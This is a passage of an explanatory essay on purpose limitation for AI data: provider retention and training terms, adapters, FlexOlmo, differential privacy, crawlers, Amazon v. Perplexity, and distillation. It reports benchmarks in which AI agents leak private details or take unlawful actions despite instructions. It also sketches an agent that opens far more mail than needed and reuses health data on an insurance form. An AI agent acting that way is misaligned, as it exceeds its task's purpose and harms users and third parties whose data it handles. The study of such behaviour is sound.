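### Old conversations under new terms

Anthropic made the clearest change of purpose among these providers. In December 2024, Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* reported that the company trained its models on prompts only in some cases and with permission, such as when a user clicked the feedback button. In August 2025, the company announced that it would train on consumers' chats if they allowed it, and would keep those chats for five years instead of 30 days.

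Anthropic gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide whether it could train on their data, after which they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out because the new policy allowed training unless users disabled the setting. Both descriptions are partly true. Requiring a choice is better than treating silence as consent, but people who want to get back to work may accept whatever setting is on the screen.

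The company limited the change to new or resumed chats. This respects the old promise fairly well, since a conversation written in 2024 under the earlier terms would not be added to a training set just because the user accepted the new ones. The limit is also easy to audit, because every conversation in the dataset should contain a message sent after its user allowed training.

Resumed chats are the weak point. If the man returns to a 2024 conversation to ask one more question, his old messages probably become available for training too, because Anthropic may use "the entire related conversation". He wrote them under different terms, and he may not realise that reopening the chat affects them. The company could avoid this by training only on messages sent after the choice, though a reply often makes little sense without the earlier messages.

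### Copies kept for safety

The main change for business customers in 2026 concerned data storage. Some had arranged zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or replies after answering. On 9 June, Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models and began keeping their prompts and replies for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one works.

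Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected its decision to require logs to be "unpopular with customers". A company that keeps no text can't later train on it, but one that stores text for 30 days needs a rule against using it for other purposes. A store of expert conversations with a leading model would be at least as tempting as the children's recordings were to Amazon.

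By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as when software flags it, and the system records each access in a log they can't alter. An auditor should check that the log also records access by programs, because a training job could copy the whole store without any reviewer opening a conversation.

Both companies have since tried to avoid holding the data themselves. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which prompts and replies stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. Software examines related conversations together, and OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of any alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar design in September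 2026, with storage in the customer's cloud account. Until that design is ready, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lets eligible customers temporarily return to zero retention.

These designs give a bank or hospital its own record of when the provider's software read the stored text. That is better evidence than a promise, but it covers only the stored copy. The provider received every prompt in order to answer it, and could have made another copy then. Anthropic says it has never trained on business data without explicit permission "and never will", but customers still have to take that largely on trust.

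### Separate adapters

Suppose the charity does want a model trained on its conversations, but doesn't want them to affect the model other organisations use. The supplier can leave the shared model unchanged and train a small add-on, or adapter, for the charity alone. If W is a table of numbers in the shared model, a common kind of adapter changes it to:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are two much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter contains 65,536 numbers for that table, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. The supplier can therefore keep a separate adapter for each customer. An adapter that small can learn less, so it tends to perform worse than full fine-tuning when the new material is very different from the model's earlier training data. The charity also misses any improvement that training on other housing charities' data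 could have brought.

If the shared model stays frozen, deleting the adapter removes everything the charity's data did to the weights. An auditor can check that the shared model didn't change by comparing its digital fingerprint from before and after the job, and can look at the serving logs to see which customers' requests used the adapter. But neither check would reveal whether the supplier had saved a second copy of the conversations to train its next shared model. The charity's version may also repeat one tenant's details to another, since both use it.

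### FlexOlmo's removable modules

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed a model that lets several organisations share the benefits of their data and withdraw their contributions later. Each data owner starts with the same model, trained on public text, then adds a module and trains it on its own computers without changing the public part. The owners hand over their modules but not their data. A component called a router selects which modules to use for each piece of text, and anyone running the model can remove a module without retraining the rest.

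The team tested the design with public web text and seven other collections, including news, code and academic papers. The combined model averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but barely affected unrelated tasks.

The researchers tested how much keeping data apart reduces performance by comparing a smaller version of FlexOlmo, built from four collections, with a similar model trained on all the data together. FlexOlmo scored 47.8 and the unrestricted model 51.5, though the unrestricted model used about twice as much computing. With the same computing as FlexOlmo and half the data, the unrestricted model scored 46.3. The researchers call the 3.7-point loss slight, but the loss was much larger on programming, where FlexOlmo scored 17.3 and the unrestricted model 27.0.

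The guarantee of complete removal is also slightly weaker if the company uses an optional last step, which tunes the whole router on public documents chosen because they resemble each owner's private data. If an owner then withdraws its module, the rest of the router has still learned from documents that the owner's data helped to select. This influence is probably tiny, and the company can eliminate it by repeating the tuning or skipping the step. Skipping it lowered the average score by 1.1 points.

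A module can leak its training data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and counted a document as extracted if any of ten attempts nearly reproduced it. A model not trained on the collection reproduced 0.1% of the documents, because some text is predictable. FlexOlmo with the mathematics module reproduced 0.7%, and an ordinary model trained on the collection reproduced 1.6%. Even 0.7% would be far too much for a collection of patients' letters, and Shi and colleagues recommend adding differential privacy for sensitive data.

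FlexOlmo suits a publisher or hospital better than an individual user, because each module has roughly 4 billion parameters and nobody will build one for each person. When a publisher's licence ends, an auditor could switch off its module and confirm that the model no longer uses it, but would need the training records to check that no other module had learned from the same articles.

### Differential privacy

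Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the finished model. During training, the company caps each person's influence on every step and adds random noise large enough to hide it. If D and D′ are datasets that differ only in one person's data, then for any set S of possible models:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Despite the noise, the model still learns patterns that thousands of people share, but it mostly doesn't learn details that appear in only a few conversations. A small customer such as the charity would therefore lose more accuracy than a company with millions of users. Even a big developer can lose a lot of performance. In 2025 Google trained VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, this way and reported that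 it performed about as well as ordinary models from some five years earlier.

An auditor has to check whether the guarantee protects a person or only a single piece of text. VaultGemma's guarantee covers passages of 1,024 tokens. If a company sets ε to 1 for each conversation, and the man has had 50 conversations, the combined guarantee may be as weak as ε = 50, which is worthless. The auditor would also have to inspect the training code and the company's calculation of ε, since nobody can confirm either by using the model.

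Even perfectly implemented differential privacy doesn't restrict what data is used for. A company that had promised never to train on private chats would still break its promise by training on them this way, and a user would find the breach almost impossible to detect. Suppose she plants one of 1,000 random strings, as in the canary test, and ε is 1 for all her data together. Her string would rank first 0.1% of the time by chance if the company kept its promise, and at most about 0.27% of the time if it didn't. An inspector would have to find the dataset export or the training job to catch the company.

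## Web crawlers and AI agents that gather data

A crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, may collect text from people who have never heard of its operator, whereas a chatbot's users have a contract with the company that holds what they write. Often the website's only record of the crawler is a line in its server log.

Suppose the mother looking for a speech therapist had posted her question on a parents' forum. When a crawler fetches the page, the forum's server records something like this:

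```
203.0.113.7 [02/Dec/2026:09:14:03] "GET /posts/speech-therapist" 200 18432 "ExampleBot/1.0"
```

The line gives the visitor's network address, the time and the page requested. The code 200 means the server supplied the page, which was 18,432 bytes long. The last item is the user-agent string, the name the visiting program gives itself. No field records the purpose of the visit. ExampleBot's operator may want to list the post in search results, add it to a model's training data, answer somebody who has just asked a chatbot about speech therapists, or do all three with one copy.

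Website operators can learn a little about a program's purpose from its pattern of visits. A program answering one person's question usually fetches a few pages within seconds, while a crawler works through thousands. But search and training both need as many pages as possible, so operators can't tell those two uses apart this way.

### Names, preferences and signatures

Since 1994, websites have been able to give crawlers instructions in a public text file called robots.txt. The forum's file might contain these lines:

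```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

OpenAI uses GPTBot to crawl pages for training and OAI-SearchBot to crawl them for search, so the forum is refusing the training crawler and allowing the search crawler. A third program, ChatGPT-User, fetches pages when they are needed to answer a user's question. Anthropic divides its crawlers in much the same way.

The file works only if the operator chooses to obey it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published a formal version of the rules in 2022 and warned that they "are not a form of access authorization".

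A crawler's name also doesn't control what happens to the copy. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company may use a single crawl for both search and training if a site admits both crawlers. That is harmless because the site agreed to both uses, but it shows that a page fetched for search is equally usable for training. If the forum admitted only the search crawler, it would rely on OpenAI to keep the page out of the training data. The mother has even less control, because the forum's owner writes the file.

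In 2025 an IETF working group began drafting a way for websites to state preferences about how their content is used instead of who visits. Under its drafts, a server could send the line "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" with a page to ask that nobody train AI models on it. Unlike a rule against GPTBot, this would also apply to a company that got the page from someone else's archive. The group struggled to agree on definitions, partly because an AI-written answer above a list of links could count as search or as AI. The line would remain a request unless a law made it binding. EU copyright law does this to some extent by letting rights holders reserve their works from data mining, but the mother's privacy doesn't depend on whether the forum has reserved its copyright.

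Another IETF group is working on signed identities for bots. At present, anyone can write a program that identifies itself as GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. Under the new method, the operator publishes a public key and signs each request with a matching secret key. A server can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can forge it without the secret one. The forum would know that a request came from OpenAI, but not what OpenAI would do with the page.

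A signature could be more useful if the operator also signed a statement of purpose with each request. The statement might be false, but the operator couldn't later alter the website's copy the way a company can alter its own register.

Some operators may not identify themselves. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which provides security for many websites, published a test of the AI search company Perplexity. Cloudflare bought new web addresses that no search engine had indexed, put up pages there, and used robots.txt to tell all crawlers to stay out. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and received details of their contents. Cloudflare said some visits came from a program that presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that fetching a page to answer a user's question isn't crawling.

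This is strong evidence that Perplexity obtained pages it had been asked not to access, just as the tests with new phone numbers were strong evidence about Facebook. But it doesn't show whether Perplexity kept the pages or used them for anything besides answering Cloudflare's questions.

### Google's shared crawler

Google handles more than 90% of general web searches in the UK, so most publishers would lose too much traffic if they blocked its crawler, Googlebot. Google also uses the pages Googlebot collects for search to produce AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown above search results.

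Since 2023, publishers have been able to add the name Google-Extended to robots.txt to keep their pages out of training for Google's Gemini models. No crawler uses this name. Googlebot visits as before, and Google applies the restriction afterwards, inside its own systems, so the publisher's server log looks the same whether or not Google respects the setting.

Google-Extended also didn't cover AI Overviews. A publisher that wanted to stay out of them could block Googlebot and disappear from search, or use a tag that also removed the preview text from its ordinary search results. In May 2025 Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, testified in an American antitrust case that Google could train its search AI on pages whose publishers had opted out of AI training, because the opt-out didn't apply to search.

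The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated this as a problem of market power. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the CMA set rules for Google and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them. In January 2026 the CMA proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features such as AI Overviews, and out of the training of AI models outside search.

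The CMA's proposal works like purpose limitation, though the CMA was not enforcing data protection law. It would let Google hold a copy of a page for one use but not for another. It is also backed by a penalty, unlike robots.txt. But Google would apply the restriction internally, where a publisher can't check it.

Cloudflare argued that the CMA should go further and make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. This would give publishers a clearer choice, but it wouldn't make it impossible for Google to use their pages for AI. If a newspaper allowed the search crawler and blocked the AI one, Google would still have the full text in its search index and could copy it to its AI systems.

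The stronger argument for separate crawlers is that they would make cheating easier to detect. A newspaper could give each crawler a version of an article containing a different harmless phrase, chosen at random. If the search crawler's phrase appeared in an AI summary, the newspaper would have good evidence that Google had used the search copy. With one shared crawler, both uses are expected to draw on the same copy. The newspaper would have to keep the differences small, because search engines penalise sites that show crawlers something different from what readers see. The CMA could get similar evidence by inspecting Google's systems, but a publisher could run this test without waiting for the CMA.

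### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent that acts for a user may not look like a bot. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI agent called the Assistant, which can find and buy things on Amazon for its user. According to the court opinion quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to navigate the site. Amazon receives requests from its customer's browser, which is logged in to the customer's account.

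Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

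In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon would probably win. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that she distinguished the customer's permission, which Perplexity had, from Amazon's authorisation, which it lacked. She ordered Perplexity to stay out of password-protected parts of the site and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order about a week later.

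On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. The court considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person", so the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of a criminal law could make ordinary people liable for using an agent. They limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" on the facts before them, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

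Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, adds that Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself, scrapes account data and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent can't see passwords. If Muse doesn't identify itself, Amazon probably recognized it by something else about its visits,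 such as their timing or network addresses.

There are good arguments for and against requiring agents to identify themselves. A shop can't protect its customers from a badly made agent that it can't recognise. But Amazon told reporters that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, so it has a commercial reason to turn them away. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman accepts that websites need some power to exclude visitors, but expects them to claim more than they need.

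The court ruled on whose visit it was and did not need to decide what Perplexity might do with the screenshots. A screenshot of a customer's order history shows what she buys and perhaps where she lives. Perplexity's servers must process it to work out where to click, but the company could also keep it to train a model or build a profile of her. In Europe, how Perplexity used the screenshots would be a separate question. Perplexity could be a controller of the screenshots even if the customer was the one visiting Amazon, especially if it used them to develop its own products.

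### An agent with access to a mailbox

Britain's ICO published a report on its early views on AI agents in January 2026. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report is not formal guidance. In the ICO's *AI'll get that* (2026), an ICO director suggested that personal agents could soon be booking flights. That example is useful for working through the risks the report describes.

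Suppose a consultant asks an agent to book her travel to a conference in Lisbon and gives it access to her mailbox of 40,000 messages. The agent needs three: the invitation with the dates, a note about the hotel, and an old booking with her frequent-flyer number. It searches for relevant messages and opens 60. One is from a friend who wants to visit Lisbon after leaving his wife. In another, a clinic moves her knee operation to the week after the conference.

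The agent opened 20 times as many messages as it needed, and it had permission to open more than 13,000 times as many. The mail provider's log records only which messages the agent opened and when. The log would be the same if the company behind the agent were also building an advertising profile.

Even someone who knew what each message said might not be able to say that reading a particular one was unnecessary. The clinic's letter could matter to the booking, because the consultant may need an aisle seat or a flexible ticket. As with the unclear X-ray, the same action can serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose.

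The company could try to avoid the question by stating its purpose as "helping you with your tasks". The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, the main chapter of the report, warns against purposes broad enough to cover everything an agent might do, and asks for a specific purpose at each stage. For the mailbox, the purpose might be "finding the dates, places and booking numbers for a trip you have asked us to arrange". An auditor could check the messages the agent opened against that purpose.

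The ICO also says that organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day. The consultant's agent could use a search tool that returns only recent messages from airlines, hotels and the conference organiser. This would probably exclude the messages from the friend and the clinic, but it would also miss an invitation that a colleague had forwarded. Some of the people the ICO consulted wanted users to choose at the outset what an agent may see, while others said that agents work better with more context. The agent could ask before opening each message, but after the first few of 60 requests the consultant would probably approve the rest without reading them.

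The problem continues after the trip if the agent stores what it learned. Suppose it saves two facts, "prefers aisle seats" and "knee operation in May". A month later the consultant asks it to compare prices for life insurance, and it enters the operation on an insurer's form. She may have to disclose the operation, but that should be her decision. The agent obtained this health data while booking a flight and has now used it for something with much more serious consequences. The ICO discusses memory mainly because a stored error can distort many later decisions, but here the stored fact is correct and still causes harm. A company could reduce the risk by labelling each memory with its original task and asking the user before the agent uses it for a different kind of task.

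It may also be unclear who is responsible. The GDPR doesn't apply to what the consultant does for purely personal reasons, but under its recitals it still applies to companies that provide the means. Those might include the company that sells the agent, the supplier of the underlying model and the operator of a flight-search tool. The authority's executive summary lists the division of responsibility along this chain among the new risks, and makes clear that organisations stay responsible for what their agents do. If the consultant's employer had supplied the agent for business trips, the employer would normally be a controller too. The friend has no dealings with any of these companies and may never learn that one of them has his email.

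Agents can at least record every step they take, which helps auditors. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, recommend an auditable chain from the source data through each inference and decision to the final action. They say that traditional data governance covers only the first stage, collection. That overlooks purpose limitation, which was written to govern later uses, but their chain would give an inspector the necessary record. For the insurance form, it would link the word "knee" to a memory, the memory to the Lisbon booking, and the booking to the clinic's letter, a trail that a human assistant who had read the same letter would not leave.

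Somebody still has to read these records, but the ICO doubts that organisations can monitor a growing number of agents and suggests they may have to rely on other agents for supervision. The records are also very sensitive, because they may repeat whatever the agent read.

### Tests of how agents behave

A company can specify a narrow purpose for its agent, but the agent may not keep to it. Two research groups have tested this by giving agents ordinary requests and checking what the agents did.

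In *PrivacyLens*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) gave language models everyday tasks, such as writing a message for a user, along with access to private information that the message should leave out. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did better when asked directly whether sharing the information would be acceptable. An agent that can state a privacy rule may therefore still break it while doing another task.

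In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents comply with EU law. They wrote 60 requests and expanded them to 600, divided equally among six areas, including data protection, discrimination and consumer protection. Each request was innocent, but an agent could break the law in carrying it out. A program compared the settings the agent chose for its software tools with a list based on the relevant laws. For instance, an agent asked to send customer records to a supplier might fail by including a field that the supplier had no right to see.

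| Model | Runs with only lawful actions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3% | 46.1–64.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.7% | 44.5–60.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.2–58.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 45.4% | 37.4–53.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.1% | 36.2–54.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 40.6% | 32.3–49.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 29.0–47.3% |

Even the best model broke a rule in almost half of its runs. Larger models did not do consistently better, as the three Qwen3 results show. Lichkovski and colleagues also put the text of the relevant laws into Gemini's instructions, but this made a negligible difference. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will follow purpose limitation just because its instructions quote Article 5.

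The researchers chose situations that offered an unlawful option, so these percentages do not measure how often agents break the law in normal use. The percentages are also averages across six areas of law, so the rate for data protection alone could be higher or lower. In the worst category, the models used the necessary tool in only about 30% of runs, and the researchers had to discard the rest. The test also stopped after the agent's first response, so it couldn't detect misuse that takes several steps, such as carrying a fact from a flight booking to an insurance form. Both studies tested models that are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

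Both tests are based on an agent's actions, so they are easy to repeat. A regulator could give a company's agent a mailbox full of invented messages and see which ones it opened and what it passed on. It could also put a unique phrase in the clinic's letter and check whether the phrase later reached an insurer. But the test would not show what the company did with its own copy of the mailbox.

### Queries that train a rival model

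AI companies have the same problem with their own customers. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model and trains another model to imitate the answers. Each question looks like ordinary use. A request to solve a programming problem and explain each step could come from a student or from a rival collecting thousands of such explanations as training data.

The relevant rule usually comes from a contract rather than data protection law. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. These terms amount to a purpose limitation on the answers. The companies that have trained on other people's words under broad readings of the law now depend on such terms to protect their own models' output.

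In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, a number a busy programmer might also reach. The misuse becomes clear only when somebody compares accounts and finds that many have similar questions, the same payment methods or the same hours of activity.

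In September, three US security agencies took up the accusation, saying that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had distilled American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. Distillation is a standard technique, but that doesn't rebut the charge that the companies broke the terms on which they obtained the models' outputs.

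People also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have a stake in the answer, and the best way to settle the question would be to examine the Chinese developers' training records.

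An AI provider can look for evidence from outside with a version of the canary test. It could give a suspicious group of accounts answers containing a harmless, randomly chosen habit of phrasing, then check whether a rival's next model has picked it up. But to find suspicious accounts, the provider has to keep and compare customers' conversations, and it might then be tempted to train on them. The same temptation could arise with the copies that Anthropic keeps for 30 days to detect attacks.
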